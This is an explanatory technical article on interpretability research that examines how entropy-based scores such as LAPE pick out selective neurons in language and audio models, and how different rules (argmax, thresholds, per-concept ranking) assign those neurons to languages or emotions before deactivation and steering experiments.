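# Assigning selective neurons to specific concepts before intervening on them

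## From recorded activations to a set of neurons for one concept

Interpretability research tries to explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal parts. One of the smallest parts that researchers study is the neuron, a single number that the network computes for each piece of its input. Some neurons are selective, meaning that they respond much more to some kinds of input, such as French text or recordings of angry speech, than to others. To test whether these neurons affect the network's behaviour, researchers switch a group of them off or turn them up while the network runs. They then check whether its handling of French or anger changes while everything else stays roughly the same.

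An experiment like this needs a list of neurons for each concept, where a *concept* is one category from a fixed, labelled set, such as seven languages or five emotions. Some methods for finding selective neurons give each neuron a single score for how selective it is, without identifying which concept it is selective for, so the researcher has to add a rule that assigns neurons to concepts. The main example is language activation probability entropy (LAPE), which *Language-Specific Neurons* (Tang, Luo and colleagues, 2024) introduced to find neurons for particular languages. *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (Zhao, Schuller and Sisman, 2026) applied LAPE to emotions, in models that take in speech as well as text.

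### What a neuron is, and when it fires

Current language models are transformers, which split their input into tokens (words or fragments of words, or short stretches of sound in audio models) and pass a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer adds something to the vector, and part of what it adds comes from its MLP block (multilayer perceptron, also called a feed-forward network), which processes each token separately. In the original design, the MLP block multiplies the token's vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function to every coordinate of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original size. A neuron is one coordinate of the nonlinear function's output, which is called the hidden layer.

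Most of the models in this literature have a slightly more complicated block, the gated MLP. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, tried several versions, found that some gave better results than the standard block, and offered no explanation of why. The version called SwiGLU has since become common, in model families that include PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen. It has three matrices where the older block had two. For a token's vector $x$ it computes

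$$g = \mathrm{SiLU}(W_g x), \qquad v = W_u x, \qquad \text{output} = W_o\,(g \odot v),$$

where $\odot$ means multiplication coordinate by coordinate. The vector $g$ is the gate. In a gated block, "neuron $n$" means the $n$-th coordinate of $g$, and its value decides how much of $v_n$ gets through to the output.

SiLU is the function $\mathrm{SiLU}(z) = z/(1+e^{-z})$. It always has the same sign as $z$. It is close to $z$ when $z is large and positive, and close to zero when $z$ is large and negative. Its minimum is about −0.28 (*Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, 2017), so gate values have no upper limit but are never more than slightly negative. This is the reason for treating a positive gate as "on" and any other gate as "off", as Tang and colleagues do when they count a neuron as firing on a token if its gate value is above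 zero.

Firing in this sense means only that the gate is open. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that $v_n$ can have either sign, so a neuron can add its output vector on one token and subtract it on another, even though its gate is wide open on both.

The rest of the model receives the product $g_n v_n$, which is a reason to record it, but counting how often it is positive barely distinguishes one language from another. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, across seven languages, gates were positive about 25% of the time and products about 50% of the time. Gates were positive around three times as often in the most active language as in the least active one, whereas products were positive about half the time in every language.

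Counting positives at the gate also ignores the size of positive values and any differences among negative ones. A neuron that opens slightly on every French token gets the same count as one that opens wide on every French token. Size can matter a lot. Ge, Yang and Nie (2026), in *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, trained very small models and found that in the larger of them (30 million parameters) only 5% of gate inputs exceeded 0.88, but these accounted for 51% of the gate's total squared output. Negative values can also be informative. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* compares whole distributions of gate values, and 63–72% of the English neurons it found had a negative average gate value on English text. The paper calls these neurons undetectable by a count of positives. That seems a bit strong, since a neuron with a negative average can still be positive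 sometimes, and more often in one language than in another, but such a count will surely miss many of them.

### Firing probabilities and the firing profile

To get from single tokens to concepts, the researcher runs inputs with known labels through the model and keeps two counts. For concept $c$, let $T_c$ be the number of tokens in all the inputs labelled $c$, leaving out padding and other special markers, and let $K_n^{(c)}$ be the number of those tokens on which neuron $n$ has a positive gate. The neuron's *firing probability* for the concept is

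$$P_n^{(c)} = \frac{K_n^{(c)}}{T_c}.$$

Here is an invented neuron, neuron A, with three emotions as the concepts:

| Concept | Tokens | Tokens with a positive gate | Firing probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anger | 6,000 | 2,400 | 0.40 |
| Joy | 5,000 | 250 | 0.05 |
| Sadness | 8,000 | 400 | 0.05 |

The neuron's *firing profile* is the last column written as a list, (0.40, 0.05, 0.05). Its entries don't have to add up to one, because each is a fraction of a different set of tokens. A neuron with the profile (0.90, 0.90, 0.90) fires more on anger than neuron A does but has no preference among the concepts.

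A neuron's profile depends on the inputs used to build it. Tang and colleagues used 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text per language. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used only speech clips whose emotion the model had already named correctly, because the model's failures would muddy the statistics. In a follow-up on models that produce speech, *Neuron-Level Emotion Control in Speech-Generative Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues (2026) asked the model to re-speak a sentence with a given emotion. They kept an attempt only if a separate classifier detected the right emotion and the model had left the words nearly unchanged. This filtering is sensible, but it means an "anger" profile from these studies describes the neuron only when the model handles anger correctly, and not when it mistakes anger for something else.

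### The pipeline

Zhao, Schuller and Sisman describe their procedure as "log-identify-intervene". It's worth splitting that into six steps, because "identify" covers more than one decision:

1. **Log.** Run the labelled inputs through the unmodified model and record the counts for every neuron and concept.
2. **Score.** Turn each neuron's firing profile into a measure of selectivity.
3. **Assign.** Decide which concept, or concepts, each selective neuron counts towards.
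4. **Build the masks.** For each concept $c$, write down the list $M_c$ of neurons to change. This list is the *mask* for $c$.
5. **Intervene.** Run the model on new inputs while changing the neurons in $M_c$ and leaving all the others alone.
6. **Measure.** Compare performance with and without the change, on concept $c$ and on the other concepts.

Masks are small relative to the model. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman mostly used 0.5% of the neurons for each emotion. Tang and colleagues kept the most selective 1% for all their languages together. In the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, that is about 3,500 of roughly 352,000 neurons.

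There are two standard interventions. *Deactivation* multiplies the gate value of every neuron in the mask by zero:

$$\tilde g_n = 0 \cdot g_n \ \text{ if } n \in M_c, \qquad \tilde g_n = g_n \ \text{ otherwise.}$$

*Steering* multiplies it by a gain above one:

$$\tilde g_n = (1+\alpha)\, g_n \ \text{ if } n \in M_c, \qquad \tilde g_n = g_n \ \text{ otherwise,} \qquad \alpha > 0.$$

Both changes happen before the product with $v$, and neither alters the model's weights. Since each neuron's direct contribution to the block's output is proportional to its gate value, deactivation removes that contribution entirely, and steering with $\alpha = 1$ doubles it. Steering amplifies the neuron's existing gate value on that token, so it can't make an inactive neuron active. For example, doubling a gate value of −0.1 gives −0.2, which is still inactive by the above-zero criterion.

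Other papers use the same words for different operations. When Tang and colleagues "activate" a language's neurons, they raise the values to their average for that language, which switches silent neurons on. The speech-generation study also tried adding a constant to each selected gate and holding each one above a fixed minimum. Setting a neuron to zero is a natural way to switch it off if firing means "above zero", but zero may not be a value the neuron usually takes. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* therefore replaces the gate value with the neuron's average over the other languages.

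The two standard interventions are deactivation, which tests whether the model needs these neurons for the concept, and steering, which tests whether increasing their activation can push the model's behaviour towards it. *Multilingual Emotion Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) uses both for these purposes.

### Self-effect, cross-effect and the gap between them

Suppose that a model, left alone, names the right emotion for 60% of anger clips and 70% of joy clips. A researcher builds a mask for each emotion, deactivates one mask at a time, and gets the following (invented) accuracies, with the change in percentage points in brackets:

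| Deactivated mask | Accuracy on anger clips | Accuracy on joy clips |
|---|---|---|
| Anger mask | 45% (−15) | 69% (−1) |
| Joy mask | 58% (−2) | 60% (−10) |

The *self-effect* of a mask is the change on its own concept, here −15 for the anger mask and −10 for the joy mask. The *cross-effect* is the average change on the other concepts, here −1 for the anger mask and −2 for the joy mask. The *self–cross gap* is the self-effect minus the cross-effect, so it is −15 − (−1) = −14 for the anger mask and −10 − (−2) = −8 for the joy mask.

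Under deactivation, a large negative gap indicates a concept-specific mask. If deactivating the anger mask had also lowered the model's score on joy clips by 15 points, its self-effect would be the same but the gap would be zero, which would suggest that those neurons matter for the task in general. Under steering, the desired result is a positive gap, with a positive self-effect and a cross-effect near zero or negative.

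The gap can't replace the two accuracy changes it is computed from, because a mask that leaves anger accuracy unchanged and raises joy accuracy by 14 points also has a gap of −14. This could happen in a multiple-choice test, since a model that answers "anger" less often has to choose other answers more often, and some of those will be right by chance. A random mask of the same size is also a useful check, because removing any 0.5% of a model's neurons might do some harm. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman ran five random masks.

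Tang and colleagues mainly report perplexity rather than accuracy. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the next token, so it rises when an intervention does damage, and a language-specific mask has a large positive self-effect on that scale. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification* divides the damage on the target language by the damage elsewhere instead of subtracting. This ratio can become very large when the damage elsewhere is close to zero, and it isn't comparable with a gap in percentage points.

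### A mask needs a concept

All of these measurements require the masks to be labelled first. The source of the labels depends on the kind of score used in step 2.

A *concept-conditioned score* assigns one number to each pair of neuron and concept. For 352,000 neurons and seven languages, this gives a table of about 2.5 million numbers. To build the French mask, the researcher sorts the French column and takes the top neurons. The simplest example is the firing probability itself, which is called LAP when used as a score. LAP may be a poor score, because a neuron that fires on everything ranks near the top of every column, but each of its values is already tied to a specific language.

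An *unconditioned score* gives each neuron one number, 352,000 in all, so there is only one column to sort. LAPE is an unconditioned score that measures how unevenly a neuron's firing is spread over the concepts, with low values meaning selective. Neuron A, with its profile of (0.40, 0.05, 0.05) for anger, joy and sadness, and a neuron B with the profile (0.05, 0.05, 0.40) are equally selective, so LAPE gives them the same value. No cut-off on the score can separate them, even though neuron A looks like a candidate for the anger mask and neuron B for the sadness mask.

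Zhao, Schuller and Sisman acknowledge that LAPE's score is "not conditioned on any specific emotion", so they map neurons to emotions by firing probability before they intervene. They describe the mapping as deterministic but do not specify the rule, which could assign each neuron either to the emotion on which it fires most often or to every emotion on which it fires often enough. Tang and colleagues use the second kind of rule for languages, with a fixed threshold, while *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) requires both low entropy and "a dominant language".

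An entropy score and an assignment rule together produce a "LAPE mask for anger", so the intervention tests both at once. If deactivating the mask leaves accuracy on anger clips unchanged, the score may have picked neurons that don't matter for any emotion, or the rule may have put neurons that do matter in the wrong masks.

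## Why a low entropy does not name a concept

LAPE doesn't provide a label because of how its formula works, which is easiest to see with example neurons. The table below lists six invented neurons and their firing probabilities for five categories of speech. They replace the two neurons from the earlier three-emotion example, and the letters A to F refer to them from here on.

| Neuron | Anger | Joy | Neutral | Sadness | Surprise | LAPE |
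|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 1.23 |
| C | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 1.23 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.11 |
| E | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.607 |
| F | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 1.46 |

Neuron A fires most often on anger, and B fires most often on sadness. C has the same pattern as A but fires a tenth as often. D has two peaks, E fires on nearly everything, and F fires often on everything except anger.

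### From a firing profile to an entropy

The calculation has two steps. Tang and colleagues first divide each of the neuron's firing probabilities by their sum over all the concepts:

$$q^{(c)} = \frac{P^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P^{(c')}}.$$

These shares add up to one. The second step is to take the Shannon entropy of the shares, a standard measure of how spread out a distribution is:

$$\text{LAPE} = -\sum_{c} q^{(c)} \ln q^{(c)},$$

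where a concept with a share of zero contributes zero. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat.

Neuron A's firing probabilities add up to one, so its shares equal those probabilities. Anger contributes 0.60 × 0.511 = 0.306, and each of the other four categories contributes 0.10 × 2.303 = 0.230, for a total entropy of 1.23. Neuron E's probabilities add up to 4.15, so its shares are 0.229 for anger and 0.193 for each of the others. These shares are almost even, so its entropy is 1.607, just below the maximum of ln 5 = 1.609 for a neuron that fires equally often on all five categories. The minimum is zero, for a neuron that fires on only one.

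Suppose that every category has the same number of tokens, and someone picks one of the neuron's firings at random. Then $q^{(c)}$ is the probability that it happened on a token of category $c$, and the entropy measures how uncertain the category is. If the entropy is low, someone who knows the profile can guess the category well, but the entropy alone doesn't tell them which category to guess, just as knowing that a coin is heavily biased doesn't tell you which side it favours.

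### Moving the peak changes nothing

Swapping two concepts in a firing profile only reorders the terms in the sum, so the entropy stays the same. This is why A and B have identical scores. A lower entropy wouldn't identify the concept either, since a neuron that fires only on anger and one that fires only on sadness both score zero.

Biologists ran into this problem well before anyone applied entropy to language neurons. Schug, Schuller and colleagues (2005), in *Promoter features related to tissue specificity as measured by Shannon entropy*, used the same formula to find genes active mainly in particular tissues, with a gene's activity level in each tissue in place of a firing probability. They pointed out that entropy measures a gene's overall specificity but does not identify the tissue. Kadota, Ye and colleagues (2006), in *ROKU*, called this "a severe disadvantage" and added a separate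 step to find the tissues.

### Firing less often changes nothing either

Multiplying all of a neuron's firing probabilities by the same number $a$ also leaves the entropy alone, because the number cancels when the shares are computed:

$$\frac{a\,P^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} a\,P^{(c')}} = \frac{P^{(c)}}{\sum_{c'} P^{(c')}}.$$

So C gets the same score as A, although C fires on 6% of anger tokens and A fires on 60%. A neuron that fires on only one token in the whole dataset has an entropy of zero, the best possible score, so a low entropy can come from sampling noise. Tang and colleagues deal with rarely active neurons by also requiring a minimum firing probability. That requirement has to use the original probabilities, since the shares don't show how often a neuron fires.

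The entropy depends on the ratios between firing probabilities. C fires six times as often on anger as on anything else, but the difference is only 5 percentage points. E's difference is 15 points, but the ratio is only about 1.2, so E looks almost completely unselective. A high ratio can also make something look specific when it is active everywhere. One of the genes that Schug and colleagues examined had an activity level of 34,183 units in the pancreas and between 250 and 1,000 in every other tissue. By its entropy, the gene counts as specific. That seems right for finding where the gene is most active, but wrong for finding all the tissues where it is active.

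### Two peaks can beat one

Neuron D fires almost as often on joy as on anger, yet it has a lower entropy than A and so ranks as more selective. This is because D's two peaks make up 88% of its total, while A's single peak makes up only 60% and the other 40% is spread over four categories. A neuron that fires equally on three emotions and never on the other two has an entropy of ln 3 = 1.10, which is lower than both A's and D's, so any cut-off that lets A through also lets that neuron through.

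A sufficiently low entropy does guarantee a single dominant concept. The entropy is a weighted average of the values $-\ln q^{(c)}$, and the smallest of these belongs to the concept with the largest share, so

$$\text{LAPE} \ge -\ln q_{\max}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad q_{\max} \ge e^{-\text{LAPE}}.$$

If a neuron's entropy is below ln 2 (about 0.69), one concept must have more than half of the total. A researcher who kept only neurons below this cut-off could be sure that each has a main concept, but would still not know which concept it is. The cut-off would also exclude neuron A, which has a clear main concept but an entropy of 1.23.

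Profiles like D's seem to be common in practice. Tang and colleagues describe low-entropy neurons as favouring "one or two" languages. They found about 23,000 language-specific neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, but their counts for the seven languages add up to 34,527, or about 1.5 languages per neuron. The exact figure depends on their threshold for assigning a neuron to a language. About 25% of the neurons they identified for Chinese and Japanese overlapped, which they attribute to the characters the two languages share.

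### A neuron that goes quiet for one concept

Neuron F could be useful for recognising anger, because its failure to fire strongly suggests that the speaker is angry. But LAPE would probably never select it, because its entropy is 1.46, closer to the maximum than to A's 1.23. The entropy is that high because most of F's firing is spread evenly over four categories.

Kadota and colleagues had the same difficulty with genes that are unusually inactive in a few tissues. In made-up examples with ten tissues, genes with unusually low activity somewhere (including one with a mixture of high and low) had entropies of 3.22 to 3.29 bits, against a maximum of 3.32 (one bit is 0.69 nats). They solved this by subtracting a robust average from each value and dropping the minus signs before computing the entropy. For F, this subtracts 0.60 and leaves (0.55, 0, 0, 0, 0), which has an entropy of zero. But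 it also turns A into (0.50, 0, 0, 0, 0), which also has an entropy of zero. The correction finds neurons like F but loses one more piece of information, which is whether the neuron fires unusually often or unusually rarely on its special concept. That is why the second step in Kadota and colleagues' method marks each outlying tissue as either high or low.

### The score depends on the list of concepts

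A neuron's share for anger is its firing probability on anger divided by the sum of its firing probabilities on all the emotions the researcher is studying. Changing the other emotions on the list can therefore change the share, even though the firing probability on anger stays the same.

If the researcher drops joy from the list, D's profile becomes (0.45, 0.04, 0.04, 0.04) and its entropy falls from 1.11 to 0.75, even though the model has not changed. D now looks like a very clean anger neuron, cleaner than A, which scores 1.00 on the same four categories.

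Adding a concept can do the opposite. Suppose the list gains frustration, and A fires on 55% of frustration tokens while B fires on 10%. A now has two peaks, at 0.60 and 0.55, and may respond to something that angry and frustrated speech share, such as loudness. B still has one peak. Yet the entropies are almost equal, at 1.44 for A and 1.42 for B, so the score barely reflects A's second peak, the change that matters most for labelling A.

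With a single concept on the list, every neuron that fires has a share of one and an entropy of zero. Tang and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs several languages to compare. The maximum entropy also changes with the length of the list, so it makes little sense to compare raw entropies from lists of different lengths. Dividing by the maximum would put them on a common scale from zero to one, but the scores would still depend on which concepts are listed. Removing joy from the list, for example, would still lower D's score from 0.69 to 0.54.

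Mondal, Sen and colleagues (2025) note in *Language-specific Neurons Do Not Facilitate Cross-Lingual Transfer* that LAPE "is dependent on the choice of the language set", which follows from its formula. They ran LAPE on the seven languages that Tang and colleagues used and on a second set of English and nine Indian languages. Only English is in both sets. In the first set, the other languages include French, Spanish, Vietnamese and Indonesian, which all use the Latin alphabet. In the second set, none of the other languages normally use it, so LAPE could label a neuron that responds to Latin letters in general as an English neuron.

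There is some evidence that writing systems matter this much. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* ran LAPE on text in languages such as Hindi, first in their usual scripts and then converted to Latin letters. Of the neurons found for either version of a language, typically fewer than 30% were found for both. The neurons for converted text also had almost no overlap with the English ones. LAPE may be unable to find general Latin-alphabet neurons in this setup, so the result doesn't show that the models lack them. If every language in a run uses Latin letters, a neuron that responds to Latin letters fires on all of them and so has a high entropy.

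Mondal and colleagues propose a score that doesn't depend on the language set. A neuron's score for a language is the share of that language's inputs on which its activation exceeds a high threshold, the 90th percentile, and they rank the neurons separately for each language. Their printed formula takes the percentile from the same neuron's activations in the same language. Read literally, this would give every neuron a score of about 10%, so the threshold presumably comes from the "overall activation distribution" mentioned in the text. With a common threshold, a neuron's Hindi score depends only on Hindi text and the threshold, and it is already labeled with the language. But because the score is computed without comparing languages, the same neuron can rank near the top for every language, as with LAP. The selected neurons were largely different from those LAPE selected.

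Any score that measures selectivity depends to some extent on the list of concepts, because selectivity is a comparison. Researchers can choose the list carefully and report it, but their choice is sometimes limited. Zhao, Schuller and Sisman used the emotions that three speech datasets label consistently, so the available labels partly determined what their emotion neurons were selective against.

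### Other scores with one number per neuron

Tang and colleagues also tried a variant of LAPE that uses a neuron's average activation in each language instead of its firing probability. This accounts for the size of the gate value, but the entropy formula is the same, so moving the peak to another language or scaling the whole profile still doesn't change the score. Unlike firing probabilities, average gate values can also be negative, and the logarithm of a negative share is undefined. In their tests on LLaMA-2, deactivating the neurons that this variant found for one language also harmed others. For example, deactivating Indonesian neurons affected Spanish.

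A different kind of formula comes from research on image classifiers. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted a measure from neuroscience into a *class selectivity index*:

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}}.$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the neuron's average activity on the class where it is most active, and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average activity across all other classes. The index is 0 if the neuron is equally active on every class and 1 if it is active on only one.

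To compute the index, a program has to find the neuron's top class, which would be a natural label for the neuron. But the formula uses that class's average activity, not its name, so the resulting number doesn't identify the class. With firing probabilities in place of average activity, A and B both get (0.60 − 0.10)/(0.60 + 0.10) = 0.71. The program could use an assignment rule that saves the name of the top class along with the number.

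Morcos and colleagues point out that a neuron with a little information about every class would have a low index, so they repeated their analyses with *mutual information*, which measures how much a neuron's activity reduces uncertainty about the class. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) makes the same point about the index. The next table compares the three scores. The mutual information figures are in nats, assume equal numbers of tokens per category, and are based only on whether the neuron fired.

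| Neuron | LAPE (low = selective) | Class selectivity index (high = selective) | Mutual information (high = informative) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.106 |
| B | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.106 |
| C | 1.23 | 0.71 | 0.008 |
| D | 1.11 | 0.53 | 0.125 |
| E | 1.607 | 0.09 | 0.016 |
| F | 1.46 | 0.13 | 0.115 |

The class selectivity index ranks A above D, because D's second peak raises the average for the other classes. Mutual information ranks A above C, because C almost never fires and so carries little information about most tokens, and it ranks F slightly above A. Such disagreements also occur in trained networks. Morcos and colleagues found that batch normalisation, a common technique for stabilising training, lowered the class selectivity of a network's units and raised their mutual information.

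The choice of score strongly affects which neurons a researcher keeps, but it does not help assign those neurons to concepts, because A and B have the same score in every column. They will also tie under any other formula that treats all concepts alike and returns one number.

Some experiments don't require knowing which class each unit prefers. *Selectivity considered harmful*, for example, used the class selectivity index to study how a network's accuracy changes when its units become less selective overall.

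### Where a label can come from

One way to identify the concept is to go back to the firing profile, or whatever data the score summarised. *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity* (2017) avoids the problem with an index for image networks that uses the class labels of the images that activate a neuron most strongly, and reports a selectivity number together with the classes behind it.

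Schug and colleagues instead added a term to the entropy for the tissue of interest. In the notation used here, their score is

$$Q^{(c)} = \text{LAPE} - \ln q^{(c)},$$

and low values mean that the neuron is specific to concept $c$. Neuron A scores 1.74 for anger and 3.53 for everything else, while B scores 1.74 for sadness and 3.53 for anger, so the tie is finally broken. D scores 1.91 for anger and 1.95 for joy, which makes it a fairly good candidate for both. Kadota and colleagues objected to this kind of result. They noticed that two of the top five entries on Schug and colleagues' list for the liver were also in the top five for the gall bladder, and argued that such genes are specific to the pair and shouldn't count as specific to either organ alone.

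A researcher could instead collect new evidence by deactivating a single neuron, checking which emotion the model now recognises less well, and labelling the neuron accordingly. Testing hundreds of thousands of neurons this way would take an enormous number of runs, and the effect of any one neuron may be too small to measure. Tang and colleagues and Zhao, Schuller and Sisman both reuse the firing probabilities. A's profile leaves little doubt about its label, but D's could justify assigning it to anger, to both anger and joy, or to neither.

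## Assigning neurons after an entropy filter

The neurons that pass an entropy filter are selective for some concept, and their firing profiles show which one. Researchers need an assignment rule to turn these profiles into masks, and the three main rules can put the same neuron in different masks.

In the examples below, the filter keeps neurons with an entropy under 1.30. These are A and C, which fire most on anger; B, which fires most on sadness; and D, which fires almost equally on anger and joy. The filter removes E, which fires on nearly everything, and F, which fires often on everything except anger. In the pseudocode, `P[n][c]` is the firing probability of neuron `n` on concept `c`.

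### The highest firing probability

The simplest rule puts each neuron in the mask of the concept on which it fires most often. This rule is usually called argmax, after the mathematical term for the input that gives a function its largest value.

```
keep = neurons with entropy below the cut-off
for each neuron n in keep:
    best = the concept c with the largest P[n][c]
    add n to mask[best]
```

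A and C go into the anger mask and B into the sadness mask. D also goes into the anger mask, because 0.45 is more than 0.43. Using the normalised shares would give the same result, since normalising divides all of a neuron's firing probabilities by the same number. Argmax, like entropy, therefore does not depend on how often a neuron fires overall, so A and C get the same assignment.

Each neuron that passes the filter goes into exactly one mask, so the masks never overlap and their sizes add up to the number of neurons that passed. But argmax always gives a label, even when there is little evidence for it. D's label depends on a difference of 2 percentage points. With 6,000 anger tokens and 5,000 joy tokens, that difference is about two standard errors if the tokens are independent. Tokens from the same clip tend to resemble each other, so the real uncertainty is larger, and a new sample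 of clips could easily change D's label to joy.

Exact ties are worse. Without the entropy filter, F would have four equally good labels: joy, neutral, sadness and surprise. NumPy's argmax function returns the first of the tied positions, so F would become a joy neuron because joy comes first alphabetically. Exact ties should be rare among neurons that fire often, but a neuron that fires only two or three times in the whole dataset can easily have one.

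A strict entropy cut-off removes the worst cases. If a neuron's entropy is below ln 2, one concept must have more than half of the total, so no other concept can tie with it for first place. However, a cut-off of ln 2 would also exclude A.

### Every concept above a threshold

The second rule adds a neuron to a concept's mask if the neuron's firing probability on that concept exceeds a fixed threshold. A neuron can therefore be in several masks, one or none.

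```
for each neuron n in keep:
    for each concept c:
        if P[n][c] > bar:
            add n to mask[c]
```

A joins the anger mask and B the sadness mask at any bar from 0.10 up to just below 0.60. C joins no mask unless the bar is below 0.06. D's assignment is sensitive to the exact bar:

| Bar | Masks that D joins |
|---|---|
| 0.40 | Anger and joy |
| 0.44 | Anger |
| 0.515 | None |

With a threshold of 0.40, the rule treats D's two peaks alike, which seems right. At 0.44, it makes the same fine distinction as argmax, which the researcher may have chosen a threshold to avoid.

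Tang and colleagues introduced this rule together with LAPE. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of firing probabilities across all neurons and languages. In the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, this came to 0.515, so a neuron counts as French only if it fires on more than half of French tokens. The 95th percentile is easy to confuse with the 95% firing probability that they use as the threshold for LAP, one of the methods they compare with LAPE.

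The bar has two functions in their method. It removes neurons that rarely fire, because a neuron must exceed it for at least one language to be selected at all, and it also supplies the labels. As a result, every selected neuron has at least one language. The full procedure appears to be:

```
bar    = 95th percentile of all values P[n][c]
active = neurons with P[n][c] > bar for at least one language c
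keep   = the neurons in active with the lowest entropy,
         as many as 1% of all neurons in the model
for each neuron n in keep:
    for each language c:
        if P[n][c] > bar:
            add n to mask[c]
```

Tang and colleagues seem to have removed the rarely active neurons before taking the lowest 1% by entropy, although the paper mentions the entropy cut-off first. They report finding around 23,000 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model, which is about 1% of its roughly 2.29 million. If they had applied the entropy cut-off first, removing the rarely active neurons would probably have left far fewer, because such neurons often have a low entropy by chance.

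A threshold as high as 0.515 also excludes neurons that are perfectly specific to one language. A neuron that fires on 40% of French tokens and never on any other language has an entropy of zero, but it is left out of the French mask. The masks therefore contain neurons that are active through much of a text in the language, and mostly leave out those that respond only to certain words or endings, even if they do so reliably.

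A Python script that the user tvkain uploaded to Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and code, implements the steps above in the same order. It has separate thresholds for removing inactive neurons and for assigning language labels, both set at the 95th percentile. Raising only the second threshold could leave some of the selected neurons without a language.

The script also shows how the settings can cancel the entropy filter. It compares English and Basque and keeps the half of all neurons with the lowest entropy. Only 5% of the firing probabilities exceed the 95th-percentile threshold, and each neuron has two, one per language, so at most 10% of the neurons can have one above it. All of these neurons fit into the half that the script keeps, and the second threshold then removes the inactive neurons that filled the remaining places. The final English mask therefore contains every neuron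 that fires often enough on English, whatever its entropy.

With seven languages, as in Tang and colleagues' main experiments, between 5% and 35% of neurons can pass the activity requirement. The method keeps only 1% of all the model's neurons, so it must use entropy to choose among those that pass. A researcher who changes the number of concepts should check that more neurons still pass than the method keeps.

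### How many neurons have more than one language

Selected neurons in the 70-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 have an average of about 1.5 languages each. Every selected neuron has at least one language, so about half are shared between languages if none has more than two, and fewer if some have three or more.

Tang and colleagues suggest that neurons in larger models tend to specialise in one language instead of being shared. Their counts don't show such a trend. Adding up the figures they give for each layer, and assuming that they selected 1% of the neurons in every model, gives the following averages:

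| LLaMA-2 model | Neurons selected (1%) | Total memberships | Languages per neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | about 3,500 | about 5,000 | 1.4 |
| 13 billion parameters | about 5,500 | about 8,200 | 1.5 |
| 70 billion parameters | about 22,900 | 34,527 | 1.5 |

Their suggestion may rest on the effects of deactivation, which could become more specific in larger models even if the neurons' firing does not.

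The paper reports an overlap of approximately 25% between Chinese and Japanese but doesn't specify the model or what the percentage is of, so the number of shared neurons is unclear. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the Chinese mask has 5,153 neurons and the Japanese mask has 5,216. They would share about 1,300 neurons if the overlap is 25% of either mask, or about 2,100 if it is 25% of the distinct neurons in the two masks combined.

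### A threshold rule for twelve smaller languages

Gurgurov, Bäumel and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Subnetwork Enhancement for Underrepresented Languages in Large Language Models*, used the threshold rule for a different purpose, to improve a model's command of twelve languages with little training data, including Maltese, Welsh, Georgian and Nepali. They found a mask of neurons for each language and retrained only the weights attached to those neurons.

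They kept the 5% of neurons with the lowest entropy and used the 95th percentile as the threshold both for removing inactive neurons and for assigning languages. They rejected "exclusive assignment to the maximally-activating language" (argmax) on the grounds that some neurons encode features that related languages share. In Llama 3.1 8B, the twelve masks have 37,547 entries in total. The model has about 459,000 neurons, so 5% is about 22,900, and each selected neuron is assigned to at least 1.6 languages on average.

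The masks of related languages, such as Slovak and Slovenian or Latvian and Lithuanian, overlap moderately. They overlap partly because of the assignment rule, since argmax would have produced no overlap. But the rule doesn't take into account which languages are related, so the overlap between these pairs is informative. It doesn't prove that the shared neurons encode shared features, because a neuron could fire often on Slovak for one reason and on Slovenian for another.

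Retraining the masks improved performance on the target languages more than retraining the whole model or an equal number of random neurons did. This is good evidence that the selected neurons are useful for this purpose. The comparison didn't include masks built with argmax from the same low-entropy neurons, so it isn't evidence for shared membership.

### A pool, then a ranking for each concept

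The third rule gives every concept a mask of the same size. Zhao, Ulgen and colleagues describe it in full in their study of emotional speech generation. They first remove neurons that don't exceed an activity threshold for any emotion. They then pool the remaining neurons with the lowest entropy. For each emotion, they sort the pool by firing probability on that emotion and take the neurons at the top.

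```
N      = number of neurons in the model
r      = fraction of neurons wanted in each mask
active = neurons with P[n][c] > bar for at least one emotion c
pool   = the 5*r*N neurons in active with the lowest entropy
for each emotion c:
    sort pool by P[n][c], highest first
    mask[c] = the first r*N neurons
```

In a model with 400,000 neurons, a fraction of 0.5% would give a pool of 10,000 neurons and five masks of 2,000. If $r$ is 20% or more, the pool can include every active neuron, and the entropy then has no effect.

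Entropy determines only which neurons enter the pool. Those neurons are then ranked as in LAP, so the masks contain the ones that fire most often on each emotion, which may not be the most selective. For example, a neuron that fires on 50% of anger tokens and never on anything else has an entropy of zero, but neuron A ranks above it for anger because A fires on 60%.

To compare the rule with the other two, we can take A, B, C and D as the pool and assign one neuron to each emotion. A has the highest firing probability on anger, B on sadness, and D on joy (0.43). No neuron in the pool fires most often on neutral speech or surprise, but each of those masks must still include one, and A and B tie for the highest probability on both, at 0.10.

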